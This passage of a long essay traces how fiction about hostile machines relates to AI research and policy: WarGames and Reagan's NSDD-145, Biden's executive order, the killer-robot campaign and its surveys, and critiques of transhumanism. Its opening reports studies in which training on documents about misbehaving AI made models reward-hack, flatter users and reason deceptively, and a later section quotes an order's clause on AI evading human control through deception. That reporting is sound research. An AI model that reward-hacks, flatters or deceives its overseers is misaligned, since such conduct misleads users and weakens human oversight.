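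*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025) reports a small test at Anthropic. Nathan Hu and colleagues trained a model on invented documents stating that Claude often engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The documents contained no worked examples. The model became more inclined to flatter users and sometimes reasoned deceptively. Further training of the kind that companies normally give their products removed the worst of this behaviour.

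In a larger experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and varied how much of the training text described good and bad AI. They then tested the models on situations where an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful or deceptive one. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised this to about half, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9 per cent. Later training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

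These results do not show that *The Terminator* has made any real system dangerous. The researchers used a language model to write the extra documents, which described choices much like those in the test, as no film script does. Their models were also far smaller than the leading systems, and the test had them choose answers to questions rather than act. Still, the experiment tests a causal claim about stories more directly than anyone has managed with people, because the researchers controlled each model's training text. It also offers developers a remedy. They can add good examples to the training text without anyone having to stop writing about hostile machines.

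## Two presidents who saw a film: Reagan in 1983 and Biden in 2023

A film can affect policy without changing public opinion if the right person sees it. Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden both watched films about dangerous computers at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, and later signed orders about computers. Journalists have credited the film in both cases, but the evidence is reasonable for Reagan and very weak for Biden.

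### *WarGames* at Camp David

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new computer games has his computer dial phone numbers in sequence. He reaches a machine at NORAD, the military command that watches for attacks on North America, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The machine also controls America's missiles, because officials have stopped trusting human crews to launch them. It keeps playing after the boy stops, and nearly starts a real war before it learns that nobody can win.

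*WarGames* opened on Friday 3 June 1983. Its co-writer Lawrence Lasker had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls phoning Nancy Reagan's office to arrange a screening. According to *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (White House, 1983), the official log of his movements, the couple watched it on 4 June. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, remembers that Mrs Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said it could and that he had done it himself, referring to a scene in which a boy works a payphone with the ring from a drinks can.

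*‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Kaplan (2016), gives the best-known account of what came next. On Wednesday 8 June, Reagan met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and described the plot in detail while some of the lawmakers hid smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145).

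### The engineer who advised the screenwriters

The break-in was plausible because an expert had helped the writers with it. Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, wanted to know whether an outsider could telephone a NORAD computer. Lasker lived a few blocks from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and its press office sent them to Willis Ware, a RAND engineer who had helped design software for the real NORAD computer. Ware had warned in April 1967 that anyone with the right skills could get into computers that shared a network. According to Kaplan, Ware said that the NORAD computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends.

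So Reagan had learned of a specialist's warning from a thriller, sixteen years after Ware first wrote it down. The reply he received was also partly connected to the film, because Vessey passed the question to Donald Latham, an old friend of Ware's who knew his views. Latham was a Pentagon official who had once worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. His work gave him a stronger reason than friendship to take the danger seriously. He knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he reasoned that those countries could eventually do the same to America.

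### What the directive ordered

The directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), required government bodies to secure any system that handled classified information, and to protect systems with other sensitive information in proportion to the threat and the possible damage. It named foreign nations, terrorist groups and criminals as the likely intruders, and divided the work as follows.

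| Who | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| A steering group of cabinet members and the heads of the CIA and the budget office, chaired by the national security adviser | Oversee the policy and report to the president on how secure the systems were |
| A committee of about twenty departments, armed services and agencies | Write the detailed policies and assess progress every year |
| The secretary of defence | Carry out the policies, approve minimum standards and supply equipment |
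| The director of the NSA | Look for weaknesses in government systems, approve security standards and equipment, and run a centre to test and certify systems |

Under the directive, officials were to encourage and advise companies and, where appropriate, help them, and the NSA could not inspect another agency's premises without permission from that agency's head. These terms are milder than Kaplan's account, which says the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including those of businesses and private citizens. Even so, it gave a secretive military agency a large role in civilian government. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, led the opposition, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 put the National Bureau of Standards in charge of standards for most civilian government computers.

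### The computer that disappeared

In *WarGames*, an outsider gets into a military computer, which then pursues a goal that nobody wants. The second danger is close to Wiener's 1960 example of a learning machine in control of nuclear weapons. The directive covers only the first danger. It defines security as protection against interception, unauthorised access and similar attempts to exploit a system, and contains nothing about machines that act on their own or about keeping people in charge of a nuclear launch.

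The film's makers wanted people to stay in control of nuclear weapons, and Lasker says that General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD when the writers visited, liked that message. Hartinger told them that the Defense Department kept pressing him to speed things up by taking people out of the process. The film therefore had a well-placed adviser on each danger, but Reagan seems to have been more interested in the boy. According to *The Reagan Presidency* (Los Angeles Times, 1991), an extract from Lou Cannon's biography, he told the congressmen that he didn't understand computers very well but that "this young man obviously did".

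How the government was organised probably mattered too. The question went to a former NSA analyst who could answer it from experience, and the NSA had methods for keeping intruders out. In 1983 no agency was responsible for preventing a computer from choosing its own goals. An official who wanted to act on that half of the plot would have struggled to propose anything beyond keeping the launch decision with people.

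David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for the boy in the film, claims in the oral history that both superpowers took systems offline after its release and put more people in charge of them. He offers no evidence, and NSDD-145 did not order either change.

### Checking the story

Most retellings, including MEL Magazine's and New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), take the exchange with Vessey from Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. Kaplan says he worked from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. These are respectable sources, but the interviews took place about thirty years after the events, and people tend to embellish good stories when they recall them.

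Some of the story is well supported. The official log confirms the screening. Cannon's account of Reagan retelling the plot appeared 25 years before Kaplan's article, and Weinberg also recalls that the president raised the film with congressmen. The date is less certain. Cannon puts the meeting two days after the screening, which would be Monday 6 June, but the log lists no such meeting that day. It lists two arms-control meetings with members of Congress on the Tuesday and one on the Wednesday. Reagan notes in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for the Wednesday that the Joint Chiefs of Staff attended a statement in the Rose Garden straight after the meeting, so Vessey could easily have been at the meeting too.

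Reagan did not mention *WarGames* in his diary entries for either day. He did record his reaction to another film that October, writing that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". But he wrote short entries about crowded days, so the omission in June proves little. Mrs Reagan may also deserve some of the credit for the question, since Weinberg remembers her asking almost the same thing four days before her husband is supposed to have asked it.

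The link between the question and the directive is weaker. On 7 September 1983 a CIA official sent a superior a note and a draft directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (CIA, 1983). According to the note, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the screening, and discussed an NSA draft. The note does not mention the film, Vessey or any question from the president.

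The same files contain the best evidence that the film influenced policy. The official warned that adding computers to the draft "significantly changes the scope" of the policy, and a CIA comparison of the two texts confirms that the 1977 directive had not specifically dealt with them. Officials were writing computers into presidential policy within three months of Reagan's question. His interest could explain that, but the NSA could have wanted the change anyway, since its own draft greatly increased its power. Another CIA paper, *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, objected that the change would affect everything from the purchase of word processors to the Bureau of Standards' research, and asked whether a military agency could lawfully do so much.

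The oral history also wrongly reports that privacy concerns prevented the directive's main committee from ever being formed. The committee had its own *Governing Procedures* (NTISSC), and in October 1986 the steering group above it issued a policy under the directive on sensitive but unclassified information (Systems Security Steering Group, 1986).

### Would NSDD-145 have come without the film?

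Reagan would probably have issued a directive on computer security without the film, though perhaps later. The Defense Department had opened a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981, and in August 1983 it published detailed criteria for judging the security of computer systems. Nobody could have written those criteria in the ten weeks since the film opened. Nine days after the screening, Reagan signed another directive, *National Security Telecommunications Policy* (White House, 1983). It dealt with keeping communications working through a war, but it shows that his staff were already revising policy in a related field.

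People outside the White House wanted action too. A House subcommittee studied computer security in 1983 and 1984, and Congress's auditors found NSDD-145 broadly in line with the subcommittee's recommendations (GAO, 1985). In the summer of 1983, the FBI also traced a series of real break-ins, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, to a group of young people in Milwaukee, and these would have embarrassed the government even if Reagan had not seen the film.

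The subcommittee is an imperfect comparison because its chairman opened a hearing that September with a clip from *WarGames*. According to New America, lawmakers also watched clips while debating the first federal law against hacking, which passed in 1984. The film's part in that law is easier to document than its part in the directive, since it gave legislators a picture of the crime to show one another. But a senator had introduced a computer crime bill as early as 1977, so again the proposal did not originate with the film.

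NSDD-145's committees, its standards and the NSA's role came out of existing institutions and arguments between them, so none of its provisions depended on *WarGames*. The film may have drawn the president's attention to the subject, and the most defensible conclusion is that it helped an existing concern reach the top of government sooner. Kaplan's stronger claim, that the film "directly influenced" policy, is plausible, but establishing it would require a memo from the summer of 1983 linking the president's question to de Graffenreid's group.

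Weinberg rejects the larger claim that films shaped Reagan's wish to be rid of nuclear weapons, saying the president held those views well before any of the Camp David screenings. The historian Griffin (2018) argues in *The Good Guys Win* that fiction was essential in forming Reagan's view of the world. They can both be right if the fiction that mattered was what Reagan had read and watched over a lifetime, in which case one film on a Saturday evening would have changed little.

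### Biden and the Entity

Forty years later, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. The film reached American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and Biden saw it on a weekend whose date isn't public. On 30 October he signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions on AI.

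The claim that the film and the order are connected comes from Bruce Reed, then deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, report his remark that if Biden had not been worried about AI already, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about". Reed assumed that Biden was already worried, and he did not say that the film led to the order or changed anything in it. He was also giving interviews to publicise the order, and a story about Tom Cruise would have helped him do that.

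Two days later, Hagy and Jones (2023) covered the remark in *Fortune* under the headline *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, reporting that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. They undermine this claim by also reporting that the order was months in the making and that, according to Reed, AI had both impressed and alarmed the president before he saw the film.

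The dates suggest that the film had very little influence on Biden's AI policy. The White House had published an outline for an "AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022. Biden questioned civil society groups about AI in San Francisco in June 2023, before the film opened. On 21 July, nine days after it opened, the administration announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Biden's cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. Unions and civil rights groups were pressing for protection against harms unrelated to rogue machines.

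Real technology influenced Biden's order more clearly than the film did. Reed said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of a person's voice into an invented conversation. Boak and O'Brien report that worries about such fakes led him to prioritize labelling AI-generated material, and in the order he directed the Commerce Department to write guidance on it. The voice demonstration is enough to explain his concern about faked voices, although the Entity also imitates a human voice in the film.

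The order's main demand on AI developers was that they tell the government when they were training very powerful models, how they were protecting them, and what their safety tests had found. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Until officials set another threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The order did not require a licence, and a company that reported a worrying result could still release its model.

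The order contained more about disobedient machines than NSDD-145 did. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered help with biological weapons and powerful cyberattacks, but also "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". That phrase could describe the Entity, but it doesn't show that anyone had the film in mind. Researchers had been warning about deceptive AI for years, and in May 2023 many of them signed a public warning about extinction, along with the heads of the leading AI companies. One would expect officials who had listened to them to include such a clause.

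Biden would almost certainly have issued the same order on about the same date without *Dead Reckoning*. At most, the film made him slightly more impatient with the pace of government than he already was. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the legal basis for its reporting requirements.

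## The campaign against killer robots

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2012 human rights groups have asked governments to ban such weapons, which they call "killer robots". Critics accuse the groups of borrowing from science fiction to frighten the public. Political scientists have tested that accusation with randomised surveys, so the evidence of fiction's influence is better here than in the cases of the two presidents who watched a film.

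### What the campaign wanted

The subject reached a wide public through *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Some of the experts it cited thought fully autonomous weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years, and Human Rights Watch wanted governments to ban them before anyone built them. On 23 April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Its opening statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a treaty against developing, producing or using such weapons.

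A ban on development would be hard to police. Inspectors can count missiles, but an army might make a remote-controlled drone autonomous just by changing its software. The campaign has since narrowed its demand. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), campaigners now want to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Navies could presumably keep ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

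Campaigners seem to have chosen the name mainly to attract journalists, according to Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who described her conversations with them on the international affairs blog Duck of Minerva. The name did attract press attention. Carpenter's *The Skynet Factor*, published by Good Authority, recounts the coverage when government experts first met in Geneva in May 2014. The *Wall Street Journal* published "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. Campaigners did more than tolerate the comparison, since their coordinator, Mary Wareham, had published a post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" that February.

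### Arguments that need no rebellion

The legal argument starts from the laws of war, which apply to autonomous weapons as to any others. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. In *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"), an account of the Geneva talks in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the International Committee of the Red Cross gives the example of a fighter who throws down his weapon. The law protects him from the moment he surrenders, but a machine may have to interpret a gesture to recognize the surrender.

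Human Rights Watch also feared that nobody would be held responsible for unlawful deaths. A commander might not have been able to foresee the weapon's actions, and no court can usefully punish a machine. Defenders of the weapons reply that commanders remain responsible for choosing to use them, and programmers for how they designed them. This reply deals well with recklessness but not with mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, though such mistakes also happen with ordinary weapons.

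Better technology might answer much of the legal argument. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes to these weapons, sets out the optimistic case that a machine can hold its fire when unsure, because it does not need to protect itself, and that fear and anger do not cloud its judgement. The moral argument would remain. On the day of the launch, Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's work on arms, said that killer robots should be rejected as "repugnant to the public conscience" (Human Rights Watch, 2013). On this view, however accurate a machine is, it does not understand that it is killing a person and cannot decide to show mercy. Critics answer that human soldiers often show no mercy either, and that it may not matter to the victim whether a person or a machine fired.

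Whether the moral argument for a ban conflicts with protecting civilians therefore depends on how accurate the weapons are. If autonomous weapons killed more civilians than human soldiers do, the legal and moral arguments would both favour a ban, but if they killed fewer, someone who opposed them only on grounds of dignity would have to accept some extra civilian deaths to keep a person in charge. Nobody has shown which is true in a real war where civilians are mixed in with fighters.

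The practical worries are accidents and who gets the weapons. America's Patriot missile system, which is highly automated, has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Machines that react faster than people might also escalate a fight before anyone can stop it. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people. These groups would probably ignore a treaty, but a treaty might still keep arms companies from mass-producing weapons that they could buy or steal.

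None of these arguments involves a machine with desires of its own. Goose would still object to a weapon that obeyed every order, and in a dictator's army the weapon's obedience would be the problem. A treaty that met all the campaign's demands would do little about superintelligence.

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film that became the best known on the campaigners' side, and showed it to diplomats in Geneva. In the film, a company boss demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers later use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. The drones do what their owners want throughout. Russell then appears on screen and says that the film combines technologies that already exist.

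That makes *Slaughterbots* a better guide to the campaign's worries than *The Terminator*, but it is still fiction. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected that its plot requires governments to mass-produce small killer drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and find no defence against such drones. Each of these forecasts needs its own evidence, and the film provides none. Governments had agreed in 2016 to set up the expert group that met that week, so the film cannot have started the talks either.

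### Testing the label

In February 2013, shortly before the campaign's launch, the lawyer Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using scare tactics centred on the "killer robots" meme. Carpenter saw that this was a causal claim. If the name frightened people, those who heard it should oppose the weapons more than those who heard a duller name.

From 10 to 12 May 2013, the polling company YouGov put Carpenter's questions to 1,000 Americans. The first question used the term "robotic weapons" for half the respondents and "lethal robots" for the other half. The second, which asked whether they supported the campaign, used "killer robots" for half and "fully autonomous weapons" for the other half. The wording made almost no difference to either answer. Overall, 55 per cent opposed the weapons, 26 per cent favoured them and 18 per cent were unsure, according to Duck of Minerva's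 *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons?* (2013).

The university's announcement, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), gives a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points for the whole sample. For a comparison between two groups of 500, the margin is about six points, so the name could have had a small effect that Carpenter missed, but an effect that small cannot account for a lead of 29 points. The comparison is also limited because every version of the question described machines making lethal decisions. People who have just read that description may not need the word "killer" to be alarmed, whereas a newspaper reader may see only the headline.

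Respondents also explained their answers in their own words, citing worries about malfunctions, machines with no conscience and dictators. One respondent who was unsure imagined "the terminator in real life". Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, but 73 per cent of the active-duty troops in the survey were opposed. That figure is weak evidence because such troops make up well under 1 per cent of American adults, so the sample probably included very few of them.

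Campaigners argued that public revulsion at killer robots should count legally, because the Martens Clause of the 1899 Hague Convention refers to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. *Start International Talks on Killer Robots*, a statement circulated by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports 68 per cent opposition. That appears to be Carpenter's result without the people who were unsure, since the 55 per cent who were opposed make up 68 per cent of the 81 per cent who had an opinion. Carpenter had found that many of the unsure leaned towards caution, which is a reason to report them.

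### Support depends on the question

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that the opposition was so firm. In an experiment published in 2016, he asked some Americans about autonomous weapons with no context, as Carpenter had, and 48 per cent were opposed and 38 per cent in favour. Support was higher among others who first read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

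Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had given respondents reasons to approve of the weapons and none to disapprove. They learned that the weapons might save soldiers, but not that they might malfunction or kill civilians. Carpenter wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if the experiment had described robots turning on their masters. A deeper objection was that a conscience is supposed to restrain people even when something is useful, so showing that usefulness tempts them does not show that they have no scruples.

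Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out unfavourable descriptions because Carpenter had already found opposition, and he wanted to see whether that opposition would survive the best case for the weapons. If it had, that would have been powerful evidence for the campaign. He also pointed out that a plain question has its own bias, since a pacifist who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

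Horowitz's experiment supports the modest claim that opinion can move. Carpenter is right that it doesn't show how far opinion would move in the other direction, which matters because voters in a real debate would hear both sides. They also disagree about whether the Martens Clause refers to what people say at first or to what they would say after hearing the arguments, a question no survey can settle. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause refers to opinion polls at all.

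A later experiment tested one of the fears that Horowitz had left out. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports that in June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp with either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Given no further information, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. When people read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of preferring the autonomous one doubled, which implies support of about 13 per cent. When the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to make that mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies support of about 60 per cent.

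So most of these people did not object on absolute principle. They seem to have assumed that a machine would kill more civilians, and a separate group of 300 did put the risk of a mistake at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the other drone. But a much larger advantage in accuracy persuaded hardly anyone else, so a sizeable minority may object on principle. Telling people that officers would be held to account made no detectable difference, although the campaign has emphasised accountability.

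These findings come from Americans who were asked about insurgents. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which reports a 2026 experiment in several countries, warns that "terrorist" targets may artificially raise approval. Opinion could be firmer in other countries, or if the weapons were used against a different enemy.

### Do the films matter?

Kevin Young and Carpenter used an experiment to study the films themselves in a 2018 article, which they summarised on the political science site Good Authority.

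1. They took a representative sample of 1,000 Americans.
2. They asked some of them about "killer robots" and the others about autonomous weapons, to test the label.
3. They gave everyone a list of popular films and television series, several of them with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen.
4. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons, so that they had the films in mind. The other half answered it afterwards.
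5. They compared the answers of the different groups, and then looked at people who had seen many of the films separately.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. The label result may not be independent of Carpenter's earlier one, since the two samples were the same size and might be the same people. Those who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and only these keenest viewers were more strongly opposed if the list of films had come first.

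Keen viewers were more opposed, but this is only a correlation and might come from whatever drew them to the films. The order of the questions did not depend on anyone's tastes, so the extra opposition among keen viewers who saw the list first is better evidence that films can affect what people say about weapons. But that evidence comes from a small part of the sample. If a tenth of the 1,000 respondents were keen viewers, for example, the comparison would be between two groups of about 50, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Researchers who look at several subgroups will also sometimes find an effect in one of them by chance. Another team would need to repeat the test with several hundred keen viewers before anyone relied on the result.

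Young and Carpenter found no general effect, but they varied only whether people had just been thinking about films, not whether they had ever seen one. Nearly every American adult has some idea of the Terminator, including those who saw the list last. If decades of such films had raised opposition equally in both halves, the experiment would have found no difference between them. Young and Carpenter suggest that Americans fear the weapons themselves more than the campaigners' language. Their evidence on the language is fair, but the films may still have helped to form the fear of the weapons.

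Scharre has raised the same question about the whole debate. ICDS (2018), an Estonian research centre, quotes him wondering whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had not made his films. Governments, at least, had other reasons to act. The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, which was too soon for the policy to be a response to it. Officials were buying increasingly automated weapons and needed rules for them.

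### What a shared image might do for the talks

Carpenter also interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) uses this material to explore how science fiction relates to policy on autonomous weapons. It builds on theories in which fiction shapes the ideas people bring to politics rather than directly causing particular decisions. For example, well-known films could give opposing camps a shared point of reference. A disarmament advocate and a weapons engineer may share few technical terms, but both can say whether a proposed system is more like RoboCop or the Terminator.

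This would be a different kind of influence from frightening voters, and surveys of the public could not detect it. Interviews might, although campaigners accused of scaremongering have good reason to play down how much films help them. Watching them at work offsets this a little, since an observer hears the jokes as well as the official answers. Even so, shared jokes may make conversation friendlier without changing a government's position.

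Despite that possible benefit, Reynolds argues that talk of Terminators draws attention away from the more mundane ways in which armies already use AI. Project Maven, an American military programme, helps process and analyse the data people use to make decisions to kill. A person may still approve each strike, so the system falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the software has influenced whom that person sees as a target.

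Some weapons that fit the definition are old. Israel's Harpy, in service long before the campaign began, flies out, looks for enemy radar signals and dives onto their source. Nobody chooses the particular radar or can call the attack off after a certain point. The Harpy looks like a small aircraft, and few people would think of it as a robot.

The films are only partly to blame for this. The campaign itself described its subject in 2013 as potential future weapons, because it wanted a ban before armies came to depend on them. The strategy was sensible, but it encouraged the idea that the problem was decades away. By November 2026 the message had changed. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes an Amnesty International official who said the weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat", as reports of their testing and use were growing.

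### Geneva, November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2013, only seven months after the campaign's launch, 117 states agreed to hold the first meeting of experts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The talks then moved slowly, because the convention works by consensus and any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

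In November 2026 the parties met for a review conference, which they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Al Bayan, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel said existing law was enough. Russia also delayed the opening session by objecting to the agenda.

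Delegates reached a compromise after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and may recommend its legal form. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The campaign called the mandate "watered-down". In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

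After more than ten years of discussing whether to write rules on autonomous weapons, governments have agreed to write some, but not to ban any type of weapon or to make the rules binding. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people and on those with unpredictable effects. It would limit the others to certain targets, areas and periods of operation, and require an effective way to switch them off. Even if governments produce a text along those lines by the end of 2028, it could be only advisory.

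If the consensus rule blocks a treaty again, willing states could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would have plenty of support, since 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call for negotiations in October. But the United States and Russia never joined the mine ban, and they could stay out of this treaty too.

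## The charge that AI risk is a transhumanist ideology

Critics of the case against superintelligence argue that talk of machines ending humanity is part of transhumanist ideology, spreads with the money of transhumanist billionaires and helps those billionaires get what they want. Parts of this are well documented. But the charge mixes claims about the idea's history and funding with claims about whether the danger is real, and evidence about where the idea came from or who paid to spread it often doesn't show whether it is true.

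### Fukuyama and the human essence

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals which idea would most threaten human welfare if people embraced it. Francis Fukuyama, a political economist who sat on the American president's bioethics council, chose transhumanism, and Bostrom published a reply the same year.

Fukuyama (2004) argued in *Transhumanism* that equality might be the movement's first victim. People have equal rights, he wrote, because they share a human essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or even intelligence. Women and black Americans had to fight for a long time before the law recognised them as fully human. Transhumanists want to modify this essence, and Fukuyama asked what rights the enhanced would claim over those left behind, most of whom would live in poor countries. He expected people to adopt the programme gradually. They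 would "nibble" at drugs and genetic tests that each looked reasonable, much as Butler's Victorians had acquired one useful machine after another.

This argument has a gap. If the essence outweighs differences in intelligence, people who become more intelligent should still have it, as should everyone else, so enhancement would give nobody a better claim to rights. Fukuyama is more convincing about how people would behave, since powerful groups have often denied rights to others on much weaker grounds. He also asked, "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?" Parents might enhance their children only because other parents had, even if no government forced them to.

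His other argument is that human traits depend on one another. Without aggression we couldn't defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would never feel love, so nobody can foresee what will happen if we change one trait. This is a good reason to be careful with any particular change. But he gave no evidence that love depends on jealousy, and doctors have always treated bodies they only partly understood.

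Fukuyama was writing about drugs and genes, and his article doesn't mention AI. Someone could agree with all of it and still think superintelligence might kill everyone. The first well-known attack on transhumanism that was also an attack on the idea of AI risk came twenty years later.

### Seven movements in one acronym

In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru had founded an AI research institute after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and Torres had been a longtermist before turning against the movement. TESCREAL stands for seven movements. The short definitions below mostly follow Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile review of the idea.

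| Movement | Central idea | Someone associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind | Julian Huxley |
| Extropianism | Intelligence should keep growing and take many posthuman forms | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans and their artificial descendants should spread through space | Ben Goertzel |
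| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better than they do | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important things in ethics | Nick Bostrom |

Gebru and Torres make a historical claim and a political one. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, their historical claim is that the seven movements are examples of a second wave of eugenics. The first wave began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, and the second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres say the movements share ancestors, members, hopes of paradise mixed with fears of doom, and discriminatory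 attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ.

Gebru and Torres's political claim is that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these ideologies and may not know how close their views are to them. They think the hope of utopia and the fear of extinction are closely linked, because both make AGI seem enormously important. Companies can then present themselves as guardians of humanity while building systems that, according to Gebru and Torres, "harm marginalized groups and centralize power".

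The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry, but nobody can write a complete list of tests for a system meant to do everything. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that the companies don't even agree on what AGI is. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems with defined tasks rather than pursue AGI.

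This argument is sound but limited. Testers can still look for particular dangers in a general system, such as resistance to being shut down, but passing those tests is little evidence against dangers nobody thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are on the opposite side of this bitter quarrel, give similar advice. They also argue that developers can't establish what a very capable system will do, and they conclude that nobody should build one yet.

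### Becker, O'Sullivan and Maréchal

Other critics make the same accusation but give a different history or motive. Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, calls the creed "the ideology of technological salvation". He spends much of his 2025 book, *More Everything Forever*, arguing that the creed's promises, such as settling space and living forever, are bad science. If he is right, that is a reason to disbelieve the promises regardless of where they came from.

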